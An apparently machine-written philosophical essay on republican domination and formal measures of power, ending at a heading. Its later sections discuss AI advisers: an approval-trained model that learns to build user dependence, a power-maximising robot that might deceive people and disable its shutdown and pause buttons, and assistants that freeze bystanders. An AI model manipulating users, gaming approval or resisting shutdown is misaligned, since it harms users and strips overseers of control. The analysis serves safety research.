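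On Frank Lovett's procedural reading, power is arbitrary unless it is reliably constrained by effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows. On Pettit's later reading, it is arbitrary unless the people subject to it control it, as Andrea controls Bob. On his early reading, it is arbitrary unless something forces it to track their interests, which he identified with those they avow or would readily avow. Samuel Arnold and John Harris defend a version of this reading in which power has to track what is good for all members of the public as citizens.

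Lovett tested the readings with a case of codified privilege. One group in a society has far more power than the others and uses it for its own benefit, without constraint. The weaker groups cannot end this, so they ask only that the powerful group's privileges be written down and that independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will still favour it.

Lovett held in 2010 that such a reform reduces domination. He even said apartheid might cease to be domination if officials strictly followed explicit rules, though it would still be oppressive. On the other two readings, the domination continues, because the weaker groups don't control the rules and nothing makes the rules serve their interests.

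Lovett is right that the reform changes something. It reduces the power of individual members of the powerful group, but not the power of the group itself. Suppose a new rule allows a member to put a weaker neighbour in the stocks but not to whip him. The neighbour then depends less on one man's mood, but the powerful group wrote the rule by itself and could presumably repeal it the same way.

Pettit had discussed a similar case in 1996. A judge who enforces discriminatory laws without any discretion doesn't dominate anyone, but the legislature behind the laws does. He then supposed that the laws were ancient and nobody could change them. One might say that the dead legislators still dominate people, or that somebody will be able to change the laws and is therefore responsible for keeping them. If neither is true, the laws still help the favoured group to dominate the others. Only this last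 answer doesn't require identifying someone who made the laws or could change them.

Each of the other readings also has a difficulty. A single citizen of a large state controls almost nothing the state does. If Pettit says a fair share of control is enough, he seems to bring in a moral notion after all. Lovett objects that the interest reading would turn a theory of domination into a theory of the common good. Relying on avowed interests avoids that, but it gives the wrong result when the powerful party has shaped what people avow. For example, the coach who taught the runner to love medals could track her avowed interests perfectly.

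Power can also serve a person's interests without being under that person's control. Suppose a court requires a trustee to manage a young heir's money strictly for the heir's good, under well-known rules, and the heir has no say. The trustee's power is arbitrary on the control reading, but not on Lovett's reading or the interest reading. People who find this arrangement acceptable for a child of ten but insulting for an adult of forty probably have control in mind.

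### Giants, bullies and carers

The most common objection to republican theory is that it finds domination nearly everywhere. Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but has no wish to, and it seems strange to say that he makes them unfree.

Kramer and Ian Carter think a theory of non-interference can explain what is wrong with slavery without this result. Even a slave whom nobody touches may be unable to do certain things together, such as speak his mind and avoid a whipping. Interference that would follow if he behaved differently already reduces his freedom, in proportion to how likely it is. This answers the argument from ingratiation well, because the flatterer is safe only while he keeps flattering. It doesn't cover a master so mild that he would put up with anything, because his slaves would count as almost entirely free.

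Suppose a runner could have either of two coaches. The first can drop her at will but is so kind that there is only a 1% chance he will do so unfairly this season. The second is spiteful but needs an independent panel's approval to drop her, and there is a 3% chance he will talk the panel into it. If only the probability of interference matters, she is freer under the first coach. A republican can agree that she is safer with the first coach but will say that he dominates her more.

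Pettit defends this by distinguishing two grounds for concern. One is that interference is probable, and the other is that someone has the power to interfere, however unlikely he is to use it. Carter could reply that people object to the mild master only because real slave owners were never so reliable. That may explain some of the reaction, but a slave who was certain of his master's mildness could still resent depending on it, and probability alone doesn't explain this resentment.

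The same distinction applies to Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to beat up only the black ones. Shapiro suggests that the bully dominates only the black children. Pettit can say that the bully dominates all the smaller children, and that the black children have a further, more urgent complaint because he is likely to attack them.

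A republican could argue that the giant no longer dominates his neighbours if the police would arrest him for assault, because he then can't attack them with impunity. Nikolas Kirby asks, in the title of a 2016 article, what the difference is between a disinterested gentle giant and a deterred criminal. Both are physically able to attack and neither will. One answer is that the criminal would be punished if he attacked, while a giant with no police force to arrest him would not. Legal deterrence doesn't make anyone perfectly safe, but Pettit's "eyeball test" requires only enough security for people to look one another in the eye without someone's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference.

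Marilyn Friedman's examples include people with a gift for persuasion, who could talk gullible neighbours out of their savings. A republican state can remove their impunity by punishing fraud, without trying to make them less persuasive, which would be unpleasant. Punishment works less well against tactics that are legal or hard to detect. If a charming man can play on his neighbours' guilt without anyone being able to prove it, he can interfere with them largely with impunity, so Pettit has to say that he dominates them to some degree. This is plausible for a cult leader, but for an ordinary charmer it is tolerable only because the degree is so small.

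Friedman and Eva Kittay also worry about carers. Someone who dresses a patient's wounds could infect them, and someone who helps him up the stairs could push him down. Friedman concludes that only actual or attempted interference dominates, while Kittay requires an abuse of the carer's power. Pettit accepts that, without laws to protect children, even loving parents dominate them. Where the law punishes abuse, a carer can still physically commit it but not with impunity, so the ordinary carer in a decent legal system is a much weaker counterexample to his account.

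Victoria Costa points out that, under Friedman's proposal, a woman who avoids her husband's violence by seduction, ingratiation or keeping out of his way would not count as dominated, because he has neither interfered nor tried to. Her case is like that of the flattering slave, and it is a strong reason to keep unused power in the account of domination. It doesn't settle whether parents or coaches can hold some such power legitimately.

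### Crowds that could gang up

For any person, however strong, and any action, some group of other people could stop her from taking it if they joined forces. Keith Dowding calls this the coalition problem. If that is enough for domination, then everybody is dominated all the time, and it makes little sense to complain about it.

Christian List and Pettit replied in 2011 that only agents dominate, and that a collection of people becomes a group agent only when its members share certain beliefs, attitudes and intentions. The students in a lecture hall could drive the professor out, but they are not organised to do it, so they don't dominate him.

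Thomas Simpson saw a difficulty in this reply. Republicans also say that citizens can control their government, and citizens are not usually organised as a group agent either. When they protest in the streets, they act as what Simpson calls a "team", whose members' wills converge on an occasion without prior agreement. If a possible team of citizens is enough to control a government, a possible team of students should be enough to dominate a professor.

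Lovett answers that only a *latent team* dominates, meaning a group whose members have already solved their coordination problem or are just about to. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet faces a latent team, because each diner can expect the others and the staff to help throw him out, whereas a student who charged the lectern could expect no such help. Pettit gives the similar example of a café full of hostile racists, who dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up in mocking her or telling her to leave.

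More generally, Pettit distinguishes between its being possible *for* an agent to interfere and its being possible *that* an agent who can interfere will come to exist, and he counts only the first as domination. Niko Kolodny objects that people who would gladly join forces against someone are likely to discover this sooner or later. Pettit agrees, but replies that the person isn't dominated until they do.

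The reply seems sound, but it has a consequence for republican politics. Citizens who would all resist a tyrant, but who each believe that nobody else would, are not a latent team, so by the standard that clears the students, they don't yet control their government. Written constitutional rights are then not enough, because people also have to expect one another to defend them.

### Two gunslingers

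Republican theorists used to assume that domination requires unequal power. Pettit argued in 1996 that if two people can each interfere with the other, each can punish the other for doing so, so neither can interfere with impunity and neither dominates.

Andreas Schmidt's counterexample is two perfectly matched gunslingers in a state of nature, where whoever draws first kills the other. Pettit's argument fails here because the victim is dead and can't retaliate. Each gunslinger is at the other's mercy, and on Schmidt's view they dominate each other. Lovett found this convincing and dropped his own requirement that domination involve unequal power.

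Callum Zavos MacRae agrees that each gunslinger depends on the other's arbitrary will but denies that this is domination. He thinks complaints about domination were always about unequal status. If he is right, even the basic case of the slave needs a different explanation. The slave's problem would be more that he ranks below his master than that he is exposed to the master's will.

Giving the weaker party an equal weapon may not reduce people's exposure to one another's power. As the case of the gunslingers shows, the weapon deters the stronger party only if the weaker can still use it after an attack.

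### Power and rank

Gädeke follows this second way of thinking when she claims that a mugger has only an opportunity to interfere and so doesn't dominate his victim. The norms that sustain a dominator's power can be informal. In one of her examples, rape is illegal, but people treat a woman's refusal as part of flirting, so they take her complaints as flirting too. Men in that society have a lasting capacity to force sex on women, whether or not a particular man ever does.

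Her account also gives a plausible result when the usual positions are reversed. Imagine that a man who has just escaped from slavery in the American South robs an elderly slave owner. For a few minutes the fugitive has the greater power to interfere. But the law still treats him as property, and anyone who meets him may send him back. It would be strange to say only that he dominates the slave owner.

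Pettit still holds that a mugger can dominate a person who generally has more power than he does. Pettit can say that the fugitive dominates the slave owner briefly and in one respect, while many others dominate the fugitive in nearly every respect. This seems accurate but rather fussy. The two accounts differ more over remedies. More police in the park might remove a mugger's opportunity, but they would do little for the women in Gädeke's example, because the police would not believe their complaints.

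Kolodny argues that the basic complaint in all of these cases is about subordination, or standing below another person. Pettit replies with the example of Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where the law gives Torvald great power over his wife. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Nora is subordinated only if Torvald exercises or endorses this power, or if she submits to it. On this reading, if Torvald were full of goodwill and regretted having the power, Nora would no longer be subordinated, even though he could change his mind the next day. Pettit concludes that subordination gives a much weaker reason to change the law than domination does.

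Attitudes matter for another reason, however. Melvin Rogers draws on nineteenth-century black American writers who wanted white Americans to lose their legal power over black people and also to stop regarding them as inferior. A law can remove a master's power without changing that attitude. Republicans can accept the change in attitude as a further demand without giving up their definition of domination.

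### Can a structure dominate?

Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents dominate. They count a law, a market or a custom as a source of domination when it helps one person dominate another.

The hardest case for these accounts is a worker who has no boss yet. She owns no land or tools, so she will have to work for somebody, and whoever hires her can dismiss her at will. Alex Gourevitch, drawing on nineteenth-century labour activists, calls this structural domination. She isn't subject to any particular employer, but she can't reasonably avoid becoming subject to one. Pettit now uses the phrase as well, for arrangements that more or less ensure that individuals or companies will dominate the people those arrangements disadvantage. On his account, the worker's complaint today is that she will be dominated once she takes a job.

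William Clare Roberts finds in Marx the stronger claim that the market itself dominates. A producer who would rather make something else has to make what is most profitable or go out of business, though nobody in particular gives the order. His position resembles that of a slave who has to consult his master's wishes before his own, but also that of a farmer who has to consult the weather. Unlike the weather, markets are made by people who could change them, so the producer has a complaint against those who could do so and don't. Pettit can accept this, since he says that a state may owe people a remedy for an injustice that no offender caused.

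### Can an algorithm dominate?

Some warehouses and delivery firms have replaced human managers with programs that set workloads, cut the hours of workers who miss their targets, and can dismiss people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. Whether such a program itself dominates the workers depends partly on whether it is an agent.

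Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no wills and so can't dominate anyone. According to Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), they add that rule by algorithm could even reduce domination, since it removes the discretion of officials who may be hungry, proud or in a bad mood. But they say that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise, the algorithm may simply transmit the will of the people who made it.

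Pettit's recent definition of an agent leaves more room for the opposite view. He says an agent is a system that reliably achieves some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of them. He counts a team of lifeguards who follow ready-made plans as a simple kind of agent. A program that keeps a warehouse on schedule by tracking its workers might also meet this definition. But he requires a dominator to be aware of its power, and it's unclear what awareness would mean for a program.

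This question may matter less to most workers than it seems to. If managers can change the program whenever they like, they dominate the workers through it. If they can no longer change it, the workers are like people under ancient laws that nobody can repeal, who Pettit thought had a complaint even without a dominator. The three readings of "arbitrary" apply in either case. Publishing the program's rules and making it follow them would be progress under Lovett's reading, but the control reading also requires that the workers be able to get the rules changed.

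Hamilton thinks advertising and social media algorithms already dominate their users. His example is a man shopping online for an engagement ring, who browses in private mode so that targeted advertisements won't reveal the surprise to his partner. He has changed his behaviour because of what the system could do, much as a slave does to avoid a whipping. The influence has the same form in both cases, but its degree is tiny in the man's case, since he can protect himself with two clicks. Hamilton's point that algorithms may shape what users think is more troubling, because users who don't notice an influence won't take precautions against it.

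### When one party is far more capable

Pettit traces domination to unequal resources and lists three kinds of remedy. Institutions can protect the weaker party, as criminal law does. They can regulate how the stronger party uses its resources, for example by banning unfair dismissal. Or they can give the weaker party resources of its own, such as education, insurance and legal aid. He calls the result *antipower*.

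None of these remedies requires the two parties to become equally capable, but they do require somebody who can check the stronger party. Republicans think that citizens can together control a state, for example, even though it is vastly stronger than any one of them.

A penalty can fail to deter an influencer who is hard to catch. Suppose that interfering is worth 10 to him, and that an authority would catch him with probability d and impose a penalty of 50. His average gain from interfering is 10 − 50d, so the penalty deters him only if d is more than 0.2. If he can reduce d to 0.05, the penalty has to be more than 200, and if nobody can detect what he does, no penalty will deter him.

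Misrepresentation makes this problem worse, because it can mislead the people doing the checking. Judges can't enforce rules against conduct they don't notice, and voters can't control an agent that decides what they know about it. Pettit compares protective laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. But antibodies work only against infections they can recognise. Hamilton argues that states are already falling behind, because technology companies operate across borders and innovate faster than governments can regulate them.

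An authority strong enough to keep up with the influencer would raise the republican worry about who checks the authority itself. Pettit answers that citizens have to constrain the state jointly, which is most plausible when they are collectively at least as well informed as the officials they watch. So the republican remedy can work despite a large gap between the influencer and the target, but probably not if there is an equally large gap between the influencer and everyone who is supposed to check him.

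### The coach who never drops anyone

The coach who could drop the runner from the team at will, with no appeal, meets all three of Pettit's clauses. He can remove her option of racing for the team. He can do so without penalty and without waiting for her to run badly. Racing for the team is also a choice she is otherwise in a position to make, though it may not be a basic liberty, in which case her complaint is real but limited. In Gädeke's wording of a point of Pettit's, the coach has turned each of her options into that option provided it is to his taste, so that her option of questioning the training plan, for example, becomes the option of questioning it provided he doesn't mind.

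He can dominate her even though he has never dropped anyone and she joined willingly. But if an equally good team would take her tomorrow, he could take very little from her by dropping her. This is why Lovett's early work makes domination depend partly on how much a person would lose by leaving. On Gädeke's account, he dominates her only if his power rests on something more lasting than luck, and here it rests on the club's rules.

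Suppose the club now asks the coach to write down his selection policy, and he writes that he may drop any runner who questions his training plan. An independent official makes sure he drops nobody for any other reason. On Lovett's reading, he dominates the runner less than before, since she knows exactly what he can drop her for. On the other two readings, little has changed, because she had no say in the rule and it doesn't serve her interests. An appeals panel elected by the runners would give them some control. But if the panel learns about each case only from the coach, he can still get rid of a runner by misrepresenting her to it.

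## Measuring the power one agent has over another

Pettit's clauses allow domination to come in degrees, but they give no way to calculate the degree. For instance, an appeals panel that the coach can sometimes mislead still reduces his power over the runner, but republican theory has no measure of how much. Political scientists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to quantify power.

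### The difference an influencer makes

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the classic definition, that an influencer has power over a target to the extent that he can get her to do something she wouldn't otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would do so anyway. A policeman has power over drivers when he makes them turn left at a junction where most would normally go straight on.

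Dahl measures the amount of power as

M = p₁ − p₂.

Here p₁ is the probability that the target does a certain thing if the influencer acts, and p₂ is the probability that she does it if he doesn't. In Dahl's example, a student, Jones, has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99%, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. A full description would add the base of this power (Dahl's right to fail students), its means (the threat) and its scope (holiday reading).

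M can be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the request makes the son go swimming instead. M doesn't depend on what the influencer intends, or on whether he gives reasons or makes threats. If the coach tells the runner her true split times, and this raises the chance of a slow start from 20% to 90%, the coach's M is 0.7. A threat with the same effect would also give 0.7. This breadth is deliberate, because Dahl wanted to capture what power, influence, control and authority have in common. But M alone can't distinguish persuasion from coercion.

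Unused power is harder to measure this way. A coach who has never threatened anyone can have a high M, because p₁ describes what would happen if he did. Suppose a confident runner would keep quiet about the training plan 95% of the time if he threatened her and 30% of the time if he didn't. His M over her is 0.65. Her teammate, who has seen other runners dropped, would also keep quiet 95% of the time if threatened, but she already does so 90% of the time without a threat. His M over the teammate is only 0.05, though she is the more intimidated of the two. A sensible measure would compare the teammate's present behaviour with what she would do if he had no power to drop her, rather than use her behaviour without a threat as the baseline.

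Dahl also doubted that powers of different kinds could be compared. For example, he could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought it was impossible to say who had more power, because any rule for combining the scope, the number of people and the change in probability would be arbitrary.

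### Empowerment

Another approach is to measure how much control the target has left. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure they called *empowerment*, which Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write as

max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ).

A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's next n actions, and Oₙ is what it observes after the last of them. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, in this case the channel from the agent's actions to its later observation.

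Suppose the runner is at a junction of four trails that lead to four different places. If she picks a trail at random, an observer who sees only where she ends up can tell which of the four she chose, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the coach closes two of the trails, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The coach's control can also be partial. Suppose two trails are open, but on one run in five the coach tosses a coin to decide which she takes. Over all her runs, she ends up where she meant to go 90% of the time, and her empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

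The score doesn't depend on why the coach closed the trails or which ones he closed. She has 1 bit whether he closed them because they were flooded or because he wanted her to run only where he could watch her. The score is also the same whether she lost the two trails she loves or two she would never have used.

An athlete who can choose among four trails has 2 bits of empowerment, whether or not her coach could close them all tomorrow, as long as the model describes what he actually does. Empowerment therefore measures how many doors are open, in Berlin's metaphor, but leaves out Pettit's concern that a doorkeeper could close them.

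### Being influenced, in bits

Abel and colleagues measure influence in the other direction, from what an agent observes to what it does, and call this the agent's *plasticity*. They measure both directions with a version of "directed information", which counts only the influence of earlier events on later ones and so can be used when two parties keep reacting to each other.

If two agents have only each other for an environment, each one's actions are the other's observations, so each agent's plasticity equals the other's empowerment. Suppose the coach tosses a coin each lap to decide whether to shout "faster" or "slower", and the runner always obeys. One bit per lap passes from him to her, which is both his empowerment and her plasticity. If she stops listening, both fall to zero. Abel and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob playing poker. The more chips Alice has, the more bets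 she can make, so she is more empowered and Bob has more to react to.

They also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of time can't add up to more than a fixed limit, which depends on how many different signals each side can send. If the coach and the runner each send one of two signals on ten occasions, either one's empowerment and plasticity can total at most 10 bits. If her copying him uses 7 of those bits, she can have at most 3 bits of influence over him, because a signal that only repeats what he just did gives him no new information.

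Abel and colleagues illustrate the competition with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can only react to it. The lever works more often in each later room, until in the last room it controls the light completely. But the competition holds only within one period. A runner who follows her coach's instructions all winter may have far more control over her races in the summer.

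On one speculative proposal, a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. A target who obeyed perfectly could therefore lose her agency, at least in relation to the person she obeys, because maximal plasticity forces her empowerment to zero. But plasticity does not measure the quality of the influence. A student who changes her answer because of a good proof is as plastic as one who changes it because the teacher frowned.

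Like Critch's infiltration, the measure is zero for any influence that never varies. If the coach shouts "slower" at the same point in every race, and the runner always slows down but would otherwise speed up, the information is 0 bits, although Dahl's M is 1.

### An adviser who can only talk

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks how much power an artificial adviser can gain if it can act only by sending messages. Oberman argues that such a system can be unsafe even though people are free to ignore any one message, because that freedom can erode over a long relationship. For example, a driver who at first checks a program's directions finds that they are usually right and stops checking. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone.

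The model is a Markov decision process in which the target follows the latest message with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Oberman calls ε the *influence coefficient*. It changes after each message:

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

The number η measures how much the message builds reliance. It is high for flattering or engaging messages and can be zero for a plain answer. Each message adds η times the share of behaviour that is still independent, 1 − ε, while existing reliance fades at the rate δ. If ε is 0.2, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the next value of ε is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.27. If the influencer keeps sending such messages, ε approaches η/(η + δ), which is two thirds in this example.

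Oberman defines the target's power as the value she can guarantee whatever the influencer says:

W = max over her policies of min over his messages of V,

where V is the total value she can expect, with later value discounted. There is one such number for each thing she might want. Suppose that a hard training session is worth 1 to the runner and a day's rest is worth 0, and that she follows an app's advice 30% of the time. The worst the app can do is to recommend rest every day, so she can guarantee herself 0.7 a day.

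Oberman presents this as a quantitative version of republican non-domination, and the resemblance is close. The measure takes the minimum over messages, so it allows for anything the influencer might want, and it gives a number for every goal she might have. An app that always recommends the session she was going to do anyway is the exact counterpart of the kindly master. She gets 1 a day, but she can still guarantee only 0.7.

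Pettit, however, asks whether the influencer could interfere with little difficulty or danger, while Oberman's minimum includes messages the influencer would be taken to court for sending. By this measure, a doctor whose patients nearly always follow her advice has great power over them, even if she would lose her licence for abusing it. A modeller could fix this by removing the punishable messages from those she can send. If the remaining messages never leave a patient worse off than the patient's own plan would, the guarantee doesn't fall at all.

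An influencer's power over a target is the most he can change the probability of any event from what it would be if she followed her default course. Over a single step, this is at most ε. If a runner trains every day by default and an app can make her rest 30% of the time, the app's power over her is 0.3. As Oberman notes, this is close to Dahl's definition, with the default course as what the target would "otherwise" do. The measure counts harmful and helpful changes equally, which suits a measure of how much one should fear an adviser.

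### Why more reliance means less power

Oberman proves that as ε rises, the value the target can guarantee never rises, whatever her preferences, and the range of outcomes the influencer can bring about never shrinks. The proof holds ε fixed within each comparison and relies on two main assumptions. The first is that when the target isn't following the advice, she acts without using any information in it. The second, which Oberman calls *Echo*, is that for anything the target could do, the influencer has a message, or a random mixture of messages, that would get her to do it with the same results.

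The proof shows that an influencer whose target follows more of his messages can reproduce the effect he would have on a target who follows fewer. Suppose one target follows 20% of messages and another follows 50%. 40% of the time, the influencer can send the second target the message he would have sent the first. The rest of the time, he can tell her to do what she was already going to do. His own message then takes effect 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, just as it would with the first target. The worst he can do to the second target is therefore at least as bad as the worst he can do to the first.

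Without Echo, the result can fail for either agent. If the influencer can only say "do B" but wants the target to do A, her greater obedience works against him. If a navigation program can only give routes better than the one the driver would have found, then the more she follows it, the more she can guarantee. Echo is plausible for a chatbot that can produce any text, but much less so for a device with three fixed messages.

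Oberman also shows that the loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, the maximum total reward is 10. If the target follows 5% of the advice, the bound is 0.05/0.01 = 5. Following even a small share of bad advice might therefore lose the target half of the maximum reward, because one wrong step can make many later ones worse.

The model's assumption that the target follows every message equally often is less realistic. A driver who accepts every suggested turn on a familiar trip would probably still refuse to drive into a lake. If people resist the worst advice more than ordinary advice, they can guarantee more than the model implies. Oberman admits that representing trust as a single number is a caricature.

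### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

Whether an influencer tries to build reliance depends on what it gains. In Oberman's example, training rewards the adviser for the user's approval. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which earns 1, or a slightly less useful answer that builds dependence, which earns 0.9. The adviser also earns ε, because a user who already relies on it questions its answers less and rates them higher. A dependence-building answer raises ε by 0.01 of the remaining independence. Each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before. Reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade during a session.

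Suppose a session lasts 15 rounds, after which the system wipes its memory and reliance returns to zero. A dependence-building answer in the first round costs 0.1. It earns back 0.01 in each of the 14 rounds that follow:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097.

This is less than 0.1, so the best policy is to answer helpfully throughout. A session of 16 rounds has one more round in which to collect, which raises the total to about 0.102 and makes building reliance the better policy.

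The threshold is sharp, but the harm just beyond it is tiny. In the sixteen-round session, the adviser's best policy includes only one dependence-building answer, because the 14 rounds left after a second would be too few to make it worthwhile. The user ends up following 1% of the advice. If the relationship has no end, the first such answer gains the adviser 0.19 in later rounds, and its best policy is to keep giving such answers for 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47% of its advice. After that, the user has too little independence left for another to be worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.99, the adviser would stop only at about 90%.

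The adviser's reward for each kind of answer is the same in all these cases. Someone who tested the system only in fifteen-round sessions would never see it build reliance, and would be wrong to conclude that it never will. The result depends on Oberman's assumption that users who rely on the adviser rate it more generously. If they didn't, the adviser would have no reason to make them reliant.

The example also affects which precautions make sense. Checking before release that no single message can change the user's behaviour by more than ε doesn't stop ε from rising, because every message passes the check automatically. A limit on ε that the conversation can't alter caps how much of her guarantee the user loses, and wiping the memory often enough removes the incentive. Neither undoes what has already happened. Suppose a runner follows an app's advice only 5% of the time, but every day the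 app recommends a session that would end her career. After 50 days, the chance that she has followed it at least once is about 92%.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman sets aside the possibility that the adviser changes what the target wants, and the model always measures her loss by her original goals. The model also leaves out loss of skill. Its default course never changes, but a driver who hasn't found her own way for a year may no longer be able to, and wiping the program's memory won't restore that ability.

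The model leaves out targets who think about the advice they receive, which is its most important omission for telling persuasion from control. In the model, a driver told to leave the motorway either leaves it or drives on as if she hadn't heard. A real driver might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Rational persuasion works this way, so the model can't represent a teacher whose pupils weigh what they hear. Oberman shows that a target who can respond like this can guarantee at least as much as one who can't. Both can guarantee the same amount if the target follows none of the advice or all of it. Whether the thinking target's guarantee falls steadily between those extremes is an open question.

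### Counting the goals a person can reach

Oberman measures how an adviser erodes power while pursuing something else. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, instead propose human power as the thing an artificial agent should try to increase. For each goal a person might have, they take the probability V that she would achieve it if she tried. With their preferred settings, her power in bits is

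log₂ (sum of V² over all her possible goals).

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by squaring the highest probability with which she can reach each goal, adding the squares, and taking log₂ of the sum. If she can choose any of k goals and be sure of reaching it, her power is log₂ k, the same as her empowerment. The two measures can differ when outcomes are uncertain. A runner who can enter either of two races has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If there are instead four races, and she can only choose between two ballots that each assign her to one of a different pair of races by coin toss, she can reach each race with probability one half. Her power is then log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits, but her empowerment is still 1 bit, because one can tell from her race which ballot she chose. Heitzig and Potham's measure seems to describe her position better.

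Heitzig and Potham's measure also allows for human error. An agent maximising someone's empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but people choose badly when they have too many. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what suits her goal. If β is 2, the best number is about six.

A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives much of the formula from axioms. For instance, a goal she can't reach should add nothing, and her power in two unconnected parts of life should be the sum of her power in each. Another axiom is that all goals count equally. The agent then doesn't have to guess what people want, but the total depends on how the modeller divides up the goals. If racing in red shoes and racing in blue shoes are separate goals, the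 runner with two races has four goals and 2 bits of power. Empowerment has the same weakness if she can see the colour of her shoes.

In a test of the 2025 version, a simulated robot shared a small grid with a person whose way was blocked by a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside.

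Their analysis of other simple situations is less reassuring. The robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if those beliefs would help them achieve more of their goals. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, since people would lose a helper if it were destroyed, and it might also disable the pause button if it considered itself helpful enough. A robot could therefore increase people's power, by this measure, while deceiving them and escaping their control.

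Part of the reason is that in the 2025 version of the measure, the robot scores people's power by what it expects to do, not by the worst it could do. It does assume that people plan cautiously, as though it might do the worst thing its commitments allow, and this gives it a reason to make binding commitments. But a kind robot that has promised nothing lowers someone's score only if her caution leads her to act differently, whereas Oberman's guarantee falls whether or not she changes anything.

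### When helping one person costs another

The discussion so far concerns an influencer and its target, but an agent that gives one person more control can take control from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager. The assistant isn't trying to hinder the manager's colleagues, but its bookings make it harder for them to arrange their own work.

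The study used a simulated five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes and three players. A user and a bystander each head for goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and an assistant learns by trial and error to help the user. Under one objective, the assistant maximises the user's empowerment, estimated by how well a player's next move predicts its position three steps later. Under the other, it infers the user's goal and helps the user reach it. Neither objective includes the bystander. The assistant *disempowers* the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random.

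Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
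| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability doesn't always make things worse for the bystander. In the last two rows, the layouts are the same but the objective matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and removes it by freezing the bystander. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment already expects the bystander to move at random, so it has less reason to interfere.

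Some assistants harmed the bystander by standing on its goal, and others by arranging the boxes into a narrow gap and standing in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because the user never needed to go there.

This last case depends heavily on the baseline. An assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free the bystander by luck, so one that does nothing about the box counts as disempowering, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant. The baseline may also make assistants that can freeze people look less harmful, since a random assistant with that ability will sometimes freeze the bystander too. The percentages therefore measure how often an assistant leaves the bystander with less power than a random one would, not the share of homes or offices in which a real assistant would harm bystanders.

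One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result.

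A simple sum also permits harsh trades. If the user gains 2 bits and the bystander loses their only bit, the total goes up. Heitzig and Potham's rule for combining people's power forbids this. With their preferred setting, the agent tries to minimize the sum of 1/N over everyone affected, where N is the effective number of goals a person can reach. If the user and the bystander can each reach two goals, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the agent leaves the bystander only one goal and gives the user a million, the sum is slightly more than 1, so no gain to the user can make up for taking away the bystander's last choice.

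## Influence that changes what the target wants

A measure of power that counts the goals a person can reach stays the same when someone changes which goal she pursues. If a coach teaches a runner to love medals, the runner can still skip a race or run for fun just as well as before, but she no longer wants to.

Most definitions of manipulation have trouble with influence that changes what the target wants. They define manipulation by comparing the influence with something about the target, such as her interests, values or reasons, and this kind of influence can change the thing used for comparison. Suppose influence counts as helpful if it gets the target more of what she wants. A thorough conversion will then always count as helpful, because the convert ends up wanting what she has. A cult that failed this test because its members were miserable could pass it by converting them more thoroughly.

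Judging influence by what the target wanted beforehand avoids the circularity of judging it by wants that the influence itself produced, but it counts against every change in what the target wants. If a teacher gets a boy who hates reading to love it, the time he then spends reading is wasted by this standard, because he didn't want to read before.

### The fox and the grapes

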